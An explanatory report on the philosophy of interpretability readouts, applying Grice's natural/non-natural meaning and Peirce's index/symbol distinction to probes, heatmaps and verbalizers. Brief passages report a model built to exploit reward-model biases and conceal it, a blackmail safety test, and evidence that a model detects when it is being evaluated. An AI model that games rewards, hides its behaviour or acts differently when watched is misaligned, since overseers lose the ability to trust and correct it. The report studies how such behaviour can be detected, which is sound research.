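# Whether interpretability evidence is a natural sign or an intended representation of a model's computation

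## What interpretability methods output, and what is being asked about it

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms a person can understand. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch that looks for the explanation in the system's internal mechanisms. This is hard for neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, computes with billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and an engineer can copy out all of them without learning why the model gave one answer rather than another. Researchers therefore build instruments that take numbers from inside the network under study, called the target model, and turn them into something a person can understand, such as a score, a heatmap, a named feature, a graph or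 an English sentence. This report calls all of these outputs "readouts".

A readout is an effect of the computation it helps people study, just as smoke is an effect of fire. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but it is not a claim about fire, so it cannot be false the way a witness's report can. Whether readouts are like smoke, like the report, or partly like each is a philosophical question with practical consequences for anyone who relies on readouts.

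### Layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector at that position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

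An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the target model computes at one layer and one position in its input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses activations from single token positions at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Chalmers estimates that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has activations of over 10,000 numbers per token, though the exact figure is proprietary.

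Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the network as divided in two at the chosen point. The layers below produce the activation, and the layers above take it as input and produce the model's output. Most interpretability methods compute something from a copy of the activation, so they don't change the model's output.

### Kinds of readout

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. Its readout is a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the activation indicates that property.

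A saliency heatmap colors the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, according to how much each part affected the output. Many methods compute this from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Such a map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues, according to which a method explains nothing about a model if randomizing the model's weights leaves the method's output unchanged.

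A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a very large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. According to Chalmers, the most powerful one in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at once. Training doesn't label the units, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and writes a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

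An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others in producing a particular output. Šekrst and Geld describe a graph that Lindsey and colleagues made in 2025 for Claude Haiku 3.5, when the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature becomes active before the answer "Austin". The features in an attribution graph belong to a replacement model, a more legible network that researchers train to imitate the original, so the graph is primarily a diagram of the replacement model.

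A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes English text. A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Activation oracles, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places in the same family, answer whatever question a user asks about an activation. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. The verbalizer's text for that run included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

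These outputs differ in how many words come with them. A heatmap has none, a probe score has a single label that its makers attached in advance, and a verbalizer's output consists entirely of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, presents this as an advantage. It says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret, whereas the new method literally speaks for itself. But fluent English does not settle whether the text is a statement about the activation or only another effect of it.

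### A probe worked by hand

The probe is the simplest place to see what the computation contributes to a readout and what people contribute. Take an invented probe for the property "the model treats this statement as true". Suppose that activations contained two numbers instead of thousands, and that the target model, on reading "The city of Paris is in France", has computed the activation h = (2, 1) at the last token. The probe has one weight for each number, w = (1, −1), and a constant called the bias, b = 0.5. It multiplies and adds to get a quantity known as the logit:

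w · h + b = (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 0.5 = 1.5

The logistic function then converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

Once training has fixed w and b, the score depends only on h, which the target model computes. If the model had computed (1, 2), the logit would have been −0.5 and the score about 0.38. In this sense the computation causes the score of 0.82, as heat causes a thermometer's reading. But the activation cannot be recovered from the score, because (5, 4) also gives a logit of 1.5, as does every other activation whose first number exceeds its second by 1.

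The phrase "treats as true" comes from the way people build probes, not from the arithmetic. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain the procedure with two statements. Researchers run "China is bigger than the Vatican" through the target model and store the resulting activation with the label "True"; they store the activation for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "False". The probe receives only the activations and labels, and training adjusts its weights until its scores match the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows this procedure with the activation of each statement's final token, using 70 percent of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Bürger and colleagues sorted unambiguous truths from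 falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

The labels affect the score because they shaped the weights. If the researchers had coded false statements as 1 and true ones as 0, the same training would have produced w = (−1, 1) and b = −0.5, and the activation (2, 1) would have scored about 0.18. But suppose that "true" and "widely believed by experts" coincide on the training statements. Changing the column heading from the first to the second would then leave every label, every weight and the score of 0.82 unchanged. Friedman and Duede raise this worry about real truth probes, since "reasonableness" or common knowledge might fit the same labels about as well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

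The wording of the readout also goes beyond the labels, which record whether each statement is true but not whether the target model treats it as true. Researchers add that claim when they interpret a successful probe. *Understanding Large Language Models*, for example, concludes from the classifier's accuracy that the model itself determines a statement's truth in its early to middle layers. This inference may be sound, and researchers have controls for testing it, but it is not part of the calculation that produced 0.82.

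### Two questions about representation

Most philosophical work on interpretability is about whether the target model's own states represent the world. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the model's inputs: the pattern bears information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding describes a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and other writers dispute some of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for example, drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible.

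Chalmers's propositional interpretability project aims to describe an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and subjective probability, because knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell what the system represents. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes.

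Whether a readout represents the target model is a separate question from whether the target model represents the world, though the two are easily confused. In Chalmers's example of a thought log, one entry says that a chess-playing system judges with credence 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. If the queen move loses, the system has misjudged the position, but the log may still represent the system accurately. If the system never made any such judgment, the log misrepresents the system, however good the move is.

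The word "representation" adds to the confusion, because machine-learning researchers often use it for any activation, whatever the activation does. Harding and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) both note this usage. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. For Harding and Chalmers, the vehicle is something inside the target model, and the content is typically a fact about a sentence, a chessboard or a city. When the question is about readouts, the vehicle is the score or sentence on the researcher's screen, and any content it has concerns the target model.

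Whether a model's states represent anything is a separate question from whether a readout of those states does. A thermometer can represent the temperature of bathwater, though the bathwater represents nothing. In the same way, a verbalizer's text might describe an activation, well or badly, even if the activation represents nothing. Conversely, an activation might represent Paris while a heatmap computed from the same network is only a trace. The model's states do affect whether some readouts are true. If no state of the model amounts to treating a statement as true, then a readout with the content "the model treats this statement as true" is always false, but it still has that content. The dispute is only about whether the readout is a natural sign or an intended representation.

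### Three candidate answers

Suppose the invented probe outputs 0.82 for a statement that the target model does not treat as true. Is anything wrong with the score?

If a readout is only a natural sign, it cannot be mistaken. Tree rings, which *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses as an example of natural information, carry information about a tree's age and would do so even if nobody had ever felled a tree. If a botanist miscounts or misreads them, the error is the botanist's. Likewise, 0.82 is just what this probe produces from the activation (2, 1), and any error belongs to the person who concluded too much from it.

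A different answer is that readouts represent because they have a function. A fuel gauge's function is to show how much fuel is in the tank, so if the needle sticks at "full" as the tank empties, the reading is false. Likewise, if design or training gave the probe the function of indicating what the target model treats as true, then 0.82 misrepresents the model, even though every step of the arithmetic was correct.

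A readout may instead represent something because people use it to do so. Researchers put the score in a paper or on a monitoring dashboard to make a claim about the target model, and the score is false because that claim is false. On this account, the same number in a file that nobody was ever going to consult might have no content.

The answer may differ between kinds of readout. A heatmap might be a natural sign, while a verbalizer's sentence might be more than a natural sign. A single output can also be a sign of one fact and a statement about another.

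### What a charge of confabulation presupposes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a verbalizer's false claims "confabulation", and Anthropic's announcement gives the method's main limitation as the fact that its explanations "can be wrong". One explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to an input that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the input. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Counting false claims makes sense only if the explanations have content, because only something with content can be false. A defender of the natural-sign answer would have to redescribe the white jacket phrase as an unusual effect that misleads readers who take it for a report.

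Some failures can be identified without presupposing that a method's output has content. If a heatmap stays the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it is useless as evidence about what the network learned, because it lacks the causal dependence that would make it a sign. The white jacket is a different sort of failure, since the verbalizer's text may depend reliably on the activation and still be false.

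The difference affects how to read published figures. Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI systems, the verbalizer's explanations indicate on 26 percent of problems that Claude is aware of being evaluated. If the explanations are natural signs, 26 percent is the frequency of a certain kind of text, and Claude's awareness is Anthropic's hypothesis about what causes that text. If the explanations have content of their own, they are themselves claims about Claude's awareness, and somebody ought to measure the verbalizer's error rate on such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation only for claims about the input text. They had no direct check for claims about whether the model believes it is being tested because, as they acknowledge, nobody can observe that belief.

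## Natural and non-natural meaning

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that the verb "mean" has two senses, which he called natural and non-natural. Spots mean measles in the natural sense, while three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense. His other example of natural meaning is a government budget that means a hard year ahead. Šekrst and Geld illustrate the distinction with smoke and fire, an example that does not appear in Grice's paper.

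### Five tests

Grice separated the two senses by looking at what people can and cannot sensibly go on to say.

Grice's most important test is whether "x means that p" entails p. Nobody can say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". A doctor who learns that the patient never had measles has to take back the claim about what the spots meant. But a passenger can say that the three rings mean the bus is full and then add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. Philosophers call meaning or information factive if it requires p to be true. Of Grice's two kinds of meaning, only natural meaning is factive.

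Another test is whether the phrase "what is meant" fits. A passenger can talk about what is meant by the three rings, but it would be odd for the doctor to conclude that "what was meant by those spots" was that the patient had measles.

Grice also asks whether somebody meant something by the sign. The conductor meant by the rings that the bus was full, or at least should have meant it, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

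Quotation marks also help distinguish non-natural from natural meaning. Three rings on the bell mean "the bus is full", as if the rings could be translated into those words, but the spots do not mean "he has measles" in that way.

The last test is whether the sentence keeps its meaning when rewritten to begin with "The fact that". "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" says about the same thing as the doctor's sentence. If the passenger's sentence is rewritten to begin with "The fact that the bell rang three times", the result may also be true, but it now treats the ringing as evidence of how crowded the bus is and no longer states what the rings mean. So if the conductor is reliable, the same three rings have both kinds of meaning.

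Grice did not claim that every use of "mean" fits neatly into one group. But he thought his distinction was better than the older one between natural and conventional signs, partly because some gestures have non-natural meaning without being conventional, and a budget can mean a hard year without being a sign of one.

### The tests applied to a probe score

The invented probe gave the activation (2, 1) a score of 0.82. Its weights and bias divide all possible activations into two regions, with a boundary where the logit is zero. For this probe, the boundary is the line where the first number minus the second, plus 0.5, equals zero. With three numbers per activation it would be a plane, and with thousands it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, which people often also call a plane. Activations score above 0.5 on the positive side of the boundary and below 0.5 on the negative side.

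The sentence "The score of 0.82 means that the activation lies on the positive side of the plane" gives the same result as the doctor's sentence on every test. Nobody can add "but the activation lies on the negative side", because an activation there, such as (1, 2), would have scored below 0.5. If engineers found that a bug had fed the probe the wrong activation, they would take the sentence back, as the doctor does. Nobody meant by the score that the activation lay where it did, so there is no "what was meant" to report or to put in quotation marks. "The fact that the score was 0.82 means that the activation lies on the positive side" is a fair restatement.

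"The score of 0.82 means that the model believes the statement" is a stronger claim. It fails as a claim of natural meaning about such scores in general, because the score can occur without the belief. Many other activations produce 0.82, and some may come from statements that the model doesn't believe. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the evidence that Claude knows when someone is testing it. Researchers made test prompts more realistic and steered the model toward or away from awareness of the test, and the verbalizer's output shifted as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model tracks the difference between evaluation and real use. But a state that encoded artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations in the same way, and it need not be a belief about being tested.

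However, researchers who find a high score without the belief don't usually withdraw their claim about what the score means. They call it a false positive or say that the probe was wrong, as passengers do with the bell. This suggests that they are using "means" in the non-natural sense, and some of the other tests support this interpretation. If a monitoring dashboard shows the score under the heading "Model believes statement", a user can ask what is meant by a high score and put the answer in quotation marks. Rewriting the claim about what a high score means to begin with "The fact that" changes the topic from what the display means to what it is evidence of.

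The comparison with the bell is weakest on who meant something. The conductor looked at the passengers before ringing, but nobody looked at this statement and this activation before choosing 0.82, and the people who wrote the heading may never have seen either. Grice had a similar difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town authority, meant this by the change. He concluded only that there seems to be some sort of reference to somebody's intentions. On the dashboard, the heading supplies that reference. Without it, the tests give little reason to think that the score has any non-natural meaning.

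### A photograph and a drawing

Grice appeals to intentions because he thinks that causes and effects alone cannot produce non-natural meaning. He considers a theory, roughly that of the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, on which a sign has non-natural meaning if it tends to produce an attitude in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker. Grice replies that people often put on a tail coat because they expect to go to a dance, and those who see them do it often conclude that they are going to one, but putting on a tail coat still doesn't mean "I am about to go to a dance". Similarly, a readout's score may regularly lead researchers to think that the model believes a statement without non-naturally meaning that the model believes it.

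Intending to produce a belief is not enough for non-natural meaning either. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene may intend the detective to suspect that man, but neither the handkerchief nor the act of leaving it means that the man is the murderer. Making the intention obvious is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and presumably intends her to recognize that intention. Grice counts this as openly letting someone know something, which he distinguishes from telling.

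To find the difference, Grice imagines two ways of informing a Mr. X that his wife is having an affair with a Mr. Y. He could show Mr. X a photograph of the two "displaying undue familiarity", or he could draw the same scene and show him the drawing. Grice wants to say that the drawing meant something non-naturally, or at least that he meant something by it, and that neither the photograph nor his showing it did.

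The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident in his own room. Its effect depends on how cameras work, not on his view of why someone is showing it to him. The drawing affects him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him. If he thinks Grice was doodling or trying to produce a work of art, it gives him no reason to suspect his wife. Grice generalizes that, roughly, a person means something non-naturally by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention.

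As with the photograph, an engineer who finds a probe score in a log file can work out which side of the plane the activation was on, whether or not anyone intended the score to be found. The engineer needs to know which probe produced the score and that the software was working, but not anyone's purpose.

### Natural signs that can fail

Grice's test makes natural meaning very demanding, and everyday signs seem not to meet the demand. Mumps occasionally causes spots, a smoke machine can produce smoke, and children ring doorbells and run away. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, conclude that a signal can carry natural information about something that is not the case. On their account, the signal only has to make the thing more probable than it would be without the signal. For a probe, the condition is:

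P(belief | high score) > P(belief | no high score)

Suppose we could count a model's beliefs. The model believes 500 of 1,000 statements, and the probe gives high scores to 450 of those 500 and to 50 of the other 500. The probability that the model believes a statement is then 450/500, or 0.9, if the score is high, and 50/500, or 0.1, if it is low. High scores carry a lot of natural information about belief, including the 50 high scores for statements the model doesn't believe. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, high scores would still carry some information, but much less.

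The philosopher Ruth Millikan also rejects the demand for certainty. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a summary of her theory, she objects that no animal could learn anything from a sign if signs had to guarantee what they signify. In a 2004 book, she instead proposes "locally recurrent" natural signs, which are reliable within a limited region of space and time. For example, certain tracks are natural signs of quail in one area but of pheasants in a neighboring area, where pheasants make the same tracks. A probe's reliability might also be local. Its high scores might correlate with belief when the statements are short sentences about geography, but with something else, such as what a character would say, when the statements come from a work of fiction. A researcher who used the probe on fiction without noticing the change would misread its scores as signs of belief.

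Millikan later acknowledged that her 2004 explanation of this kind of information was confusing. Bar-On's *Summary Notes*, written for a reading group and lightly edited by Millikan, describes a newer version of the view from her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts*. In this version, two kinds of state of affairs must be correlated, and the correlation may be imperfect but must continue for a non-accidental reason. A particular sign carries the information only if what it signifies exists and the two go together on this occasion for the same reason that they generally do. In the invented count, the 450 high scores for believed statements could carry the information that the model believes them, but the other 50 could not. If a bug made the probe output 0.82 for every statement, even a score that happened to coincide with a belief would not be a sign of it.

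Millikan's view of the 50 misleading scores is closer to Scarantino and Piccinini's than it seems, and neither view makes any of the scores false. Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish information *about* the model's believing a statement from the information *that* the model believes it. A high score can carry the first kind when the model doesn't believe the statement, but the second kind requires the belief. They say a standard doorbell carries the information that a visitor is probably at the door, which can be true when nobody is there. Similarly, each of the 50 scores would carry the information that the model probably believes the statement.

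### Misleading without asserting

Grice's entailment test still works if natural signs are only probable, but it then applies to a claim about probability. Someone who says "The score means that the model probably believes the statement" can add that the model doesn't believe it in this case, but not that high scores make belief no more likely. If they learned that high scores don't make belief more likely, they would have to withdraw their original claim, as the doctor does on learning that the patient never had measles.

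If a conductor rang the bell three times at random moments, the rings would still mean "the bus is full", but they would usually be false, and passengers could learn nothing from them about how crowded the bus was. A signal can keep its non-natural meaning without any correlation with the facts, but it is a natural sign of a fact only if it is connected to that fact. Similarly, if high scores had nothing to do with belief, they would not be natural signs of belief, but the heading on the dashboard would still be a claim about belief.

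An unreliable natural sign can mislead. Scarantino and Piccinini give the example of an animal that mistakes a harmless creature for a predator because it sounds like one. The animal is wrong, but the sound doesn't assert anything. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan also holds that intentional signs can be false but natural signs cannot. Scarantino and Piccinini define a representation as something that can be wrong, and their example is the sentence "Water is not H2O", which represents that water is not H2O even though it is.

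The distinction also affects how to read the score of 0.82, which looks like a probability. Suppose the model believes only 60 percent of the statements that score close to 0.82. As a natural sign, the score then indicates a 60 percent chance of belief, because what it is evidence for depends on actual frequencies rather than the printed digits. A reader who assumes an 82 percent chance has misread the sign. But if the dashboard's heading is "Probability that the model believes this", the display misrepresents the chance as 82 percent.

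The strength of a natural sign also depends partly on who interprets it. In Bar-On's notes, a sign's strength for an animal is the strength of the correlation within the class of cases the animal relies on to interpret it. So the same probe score may be strong evidence for a researcher who knows that the probe works on geography, and weak evidence for one who treats geography and fiction as one class. The notes set no minimum strength, because even a weak correlation is worth responding to if ignoring it could be disastrous. A safety team might reasonably investigate every alarm from a probe, even if most of them are false.

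### When an auditor shows the score

People often show natural signs to each other on purpose. Grice describes a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and a father who leaves out the china his daughter broke so that his wife will see it. In his view, both let someone know something without telling them. Teaching material from the Open University considers what would change if Grice handed Mr. X the photograph in person and wanted Mr. X to notice why. The photograph would still have at best natural meaning, since anyone who said it meant there was an affair would have to take that back if there was no affair. An auditor who hands over a probe's raw log and lets readers draw their own conclusions is in much the same position.

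An audit report usually involves non-natural meaning as well. Suppose the auditor prints 0.82 in a table, next to the statement and under the heading "Model believes statement". Readers who didn't watch the probe run accept that it produced this number for this statement because they take the auditor to be informing them of it. If they thought the table was a layout sample filled with dummy numbers, they would conclude nothing about the model, just as Mr. X would conclude nothing from a drawing he took to be a doodle. So on Grice's account, the auditor means by the printed score that the probe gave this output and, because of the heading, that the model believes the statement. If the model doesn't believe it, the auditor has made a false claim, even if the auditor was being honest.

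Whether the score also means this is harder to settle. Grice proposes that "x meant something", in the non-natural sense, is roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x". The printed score would then mean what the auditor meant by it, but the same number had no such meaning in the log before the auditor opened the file. Grice allows for this in his discussion of frowning. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, while a deliberate frown that looks the same can mean something non-naturally because of what the person frowning intends.

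Grice's account is harder to apply when no person shows the readout to anyone. Šekrst and Geld describe an auditing game in which an AI agent investigated a model. Researchers had designed the model to exploit biases in its reward model, which scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Using a verbalizer, the agent found the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data responsible. The agent used the verbalizer's text as evidence, but nobody had written that text to inform it. On Grice's account, the text could mean something non-naturally only through the intentions of the people who built the system, or through the agent's own intentions if it has any. If the text could be false regardless of such intentions, its content needs another explanation.

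## Indexical signs and the case of photographs

The American philosopher Peirce (1994), in the posthumous *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, divides signs into icons, indices and symbols according to what connects a sign to its object, the thing it signifies. This classification is older than Grice's. It first appeared in an 1867 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*.

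### Icon, index and symbol

An icon signifies its object by resembling it, as a pencil streak can stand for a geometrical line. An index signifies its object "by virtue of being really affected by that Object". Peirce's examples include a weathercock, which the wind turns, and a bullet hole, which is a sign of a shot. A symbol signifies through habit or convention, as the word "bird" does.

Peirce distinguishes icons, indices and symbols by what would happen if the object or the interpreter were missing. A pencil streak is an icon of a geometrical line because it would still look like one if geometrical lines did not exist. A bullet hole is an index of a shot because it would not exist without the shot, but would still be there if nobody connected the two. A word is a symbol because it would signify nothing if nobody understood it.

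This seems to conflict with Peirce's claim that nothing is a sign unless somebody interprets it as one. The two claims are compatible if the bullet hole's connection with the shot makes it able to serve as a sign before anyone sees it, and an observer then uses it as one. Similarly, a probe score in an unread log file is able to serve as a sign, though nobody has used it as one yet.

Usually only some features of a sign matter to what it signifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a molehill, which signifies a mole because moles make molehills. The molehill's color depends on the soil and has little to do with moles. Similarly, the digits of a probe score depend on the activation, but the font used to display them doesn't.

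### Indices and the word "here"

Philosophers of language use the related term "indexical" for words such as "I", "here" and "that", whose reference changes with the speaker and the situation. Peirce counted some of these words as indices. If someone asks where a fire is and hears "Within a thousand yards of here", the word "here" works like a finger pointing at the ground. But Peirce also noted that the thing "that" refers to doesn't affect the word directly, as a caller does when making a telephone bell ring.

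A probe score is an index, like the ringing bell, but the phrase "this activation" in a research paper is an indexical. The rules of English and the surrounding text determine which activation the phrase refers to, even if that activation never affected the writer.

### What an index leaves out

Peirce wrote that "icons and indices assert nothing." If a sentence could translate an index, the sentence would be something like "See there!" or "Look out!" A tremendous thunderbolt indicates that something considerable has happened, but people who hear it may not know what.

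Peirce describes a man on a country road who tells another, "The chimney of that house is on fire." The second man looks around and sees the house. A few miles on, the second man repeats the sentence to a stranger, who asks which house he means. Answering "a house with green blinds and a verandah" doesn't help, because the stranger needs an index to connect him with the house. The rest of the sentence describes what is happening to it.

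Peirce allows that some indices convey information, and he holds that a sign that conveys information is either true or false. A weathercock conveys where the wind is coming from because it is both an index and a kind of icon. It is an index because the wind moves it, and a kind of icon because it lines up with the wind's direction.

It is less clear how a weathercock could be false. One that has rusted in place no longer responds to the wind, so it has lost the connection that made it an index of the wind's direction. People can call it wrong only if they assume it is still supposed to show that direction. That assumption needs another basis, such as the purpose of the person who put it on the roof.

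Most signs are mixtures of icon, index and symbol, and Peirce doubts that anyone could find an absolutely pure index. When a man points and tells a child "There is a balloon", his arm is an index and his words are symbols. If the child asks what a balloon is and he compares it to a big soap bubble, he adds an icon. A captioned photograph also combines all three. The caption is a symbol, and the photograph resembles its subject as an icon does, but Peirce classes the photograph with the indices because light "physically forced" it to match the subject point by point.

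### Scruton's argument that photographs do not represent

Grice used a photograph as an example of something that informs without having non-natural meaning. Later philosophers have debated whether a photograph's causal origin prevents it from representing, and that debate is the closest philosophy has come to a detailed discussion of readouts.

Scruton (1981), in *Photography and Representation*, argues that an "ideal photograph" cannot represent its subject. He doesn't mean an especially good photograph. The ideal photograph is a logical fiction that has only the features that distinguish photography from painting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

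1. A picture represents its subject only if the picture itself expresses a thought about that subject.
2. A painting can do this because its relation to its subject is intentional, which means that the relation depends on what the painter had in mind. A painting of a man need not show any actual man, and if it does, he need not have looked that way.
3. An ideal photograph's relation to its subject is causal. If it is a photograph of a man, a particular man was in front of the camera and looked roughly like that at that moment.
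4. The photographer usually has intentions, but they are not part of what makes the picture a photograph of that man.
5. So an ideal photograph expresses no thought about its subject and does not represent it.

An obvious counterexample is a photograph of a drunken tramp titled "Silenus", after the drunken companion of the god Dionysus. The photograph seems to represent a fictional character. Scruton replies that he could achieve the same thing by pointing at the tramp in the street and saying "Silenus". The camera only points, and nobody thinks that a finger represents what it points at. In Peirce's terms, the photograph is an index and the title is a symbol.

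Scruton also imagines an electron microscope that punches a coded record of a crystal's atomic structure onto ticker tape. If the tape represents the structure just because people can work out the structure from it, then every effect that reveals its cause is a representation. He considers that concept of representation too broad to be interesting.

His conclusion concerns only what makes a picture a work of representational art. He accepts that someone could use a photograph of Lenin to represent Lenin, just as they could use a potato. So even if his argument succeeds, an auditor can still use a heatmap to make a false claim. The argument would show only that the claim doesn't come from the heatmap's causal origin.

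### Framing, exposure and development

The main reply to Scruton is that photographers affect what a picture shows by choosing where to stand, what to leave out of the frame, how long to expose the film and how to develop it. A photographer who prints a picture of a factory very dark may be expressing the thought that the factory is sinister. The factory still caused the image, so a picture can express a thought even when its subject caused it.

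Scruton answers that choosing a view doesn't turn it into a representation. Someone can set up an empty frame in a street so that it hides an ugly tower and shows a pretty lane, but anyone who looks through it still sees the street itself. He adds that photographers cannot control most details, such as freckles or the dust on a sleeve, and that those who retouch them have begun to paint.

This answer works better for framing than for printing, because the darkness of the print comes from a decision about how the factory should look. Phillips says in *Photography and causation* (2009) that replies about the photographer's intentions cannot force Scruton to give up his ideal photograph. That is true, since Scruton defined it to exclude those intentions. But the definition also limits what he has proved, because actual photographs can have features that the ideal one lacks.

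A different reply appeals to a causal theory, described in Cavedon-Taylor's *Arrangement and Timing*, on which photographs get their depictive content from the world, while handmade pictures get theirs from their makers' states of mind about the world. Cavedon-Taylor objects that this theory seems to leave the photographer no role in producing the picture.

Researchers make similar choices about readouts. Choosing to record layer 24 is like framing a street photograph. It determines which activation people examine, but not what the activation is. Choosing a heatmap's color scale is more like choosing how dark to print a photograph, since it can make a weak effect look strong.

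### Transparency and traces

Walton (1984) argues in *Transparent Pictures* that photographs do more than provide evidence, because a person who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative, much as people see distant things through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, give three reasons for his view. First, if the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have been different. Second, this dependence doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs, whereas a painter who wrongly thought that the relative was smiling would have painted a smile. Third, things that are easy to confuse in photographs usually really look alike.

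The philosopher Gregory Currie calls the second feature "natural dependence". It makes a photograph a trace of its subject, as a footprint is a trace of a foot. A painting is more like testimony, because what it shows depends on what the painter believed.

Walton needs the third reason because of an imaginary machine that closely resembles a verbalizer. *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) explains that the machine detects light and prints a description of the scene. Nobody's beliefs affect the description, but Walton thinks that reading it is obviously not seeing the scene. Readers of a description might confuse a house with a horse or a hearse because the words look alike, whereas people looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, are more likely to mistake it for a barn.

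The blog post reports errors of the first kind in Midjourney, which makes pictures from written prompts. The prompt "Karl Marx" reliably produced pictures that looked like Marx, but "Karl Marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment and a bird on a door knob, among other things. Readers of a verbalizer's text are prone to such errors too. A researcher who misreads "the model trusts the user" as "the model tests the user" has confused two states that may have little in common. So by Walton's standard, a verbalizer doesn't let anyone see an activation, even if no belief comes between the activation and the text.

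Cohen and Meskin reject Walton's claim that people see through photographs because photographs, unlike mirrors and telescopes, don't carry information about where an object is in relation to the viewer. If someone walks across a room with a photograph of their grandmother, their position relative to her changes but the picture stays the same. The question remains open, and *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's view.

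Cohen and Meskin think this limitation helps explain why photographs are so useful as evidence. A photograph shows what something looked like even to people who have no idea where it is. An accurate portrait can do this too, but people usually trust portraits less. Cohen and Meskin attribute the difference to how viewers classify pictures. Viewers believe that photographs generally carry information about how things look, so they trust a picture they recognize as a photograph. They recognize an accurate portrait only as a portrait, and they know that many portraits are inaccurate. Illustrations in bird guides are an exception, because bird-watchers recognize them as a type and expect them to be accurate.

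A researcher who has only a verbalizer's text cannot tell its accurate sentences from its inaccurate ones, just as a viewer who has only a set of portraits cannot tell which are accurate. Without independent evidence about a particular sentence, the researcher has to trust it as much as the verbalizer's sentences deserve in general.

### The parts of three readouts

A raw activation dump is a file that contains a copy of an activation's numbers. Suppose a file named "layer 24, last token" contains the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example. The target model's computation caused the file to contain these values and not others, so the values are an index of the activation. They are also an icon, because they match the activation's numbers in the same order. The digits "2" and "1" are symbols, and so are the words in the file name. If a bug saved the activation from layer 23 under this name,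 the name would be false, but the numbers would still be a trace of layer 23. An expert may learn a lot from the numbers alone, but like Scruton's ticker tape, they don't describe what the activation does.

In a saliency heatmap laid over a photograph, the pattern of strong and weak color is an index if the network's computation produces it, which researchers can check by randomizing the network's weights and seeing whether the pattern changes. The layout is an icon because the position of the color shows where in the photograph the network was sensitive. A patch over a dog's ear, for example, corresponds to the pixels that show the ear. The color code is a symbol, since the designers could have used blue instead of red for the strongest effects. A title such as "What the network looked at" is also a symbol, and it makes a much stronger claim than the pattern supports.

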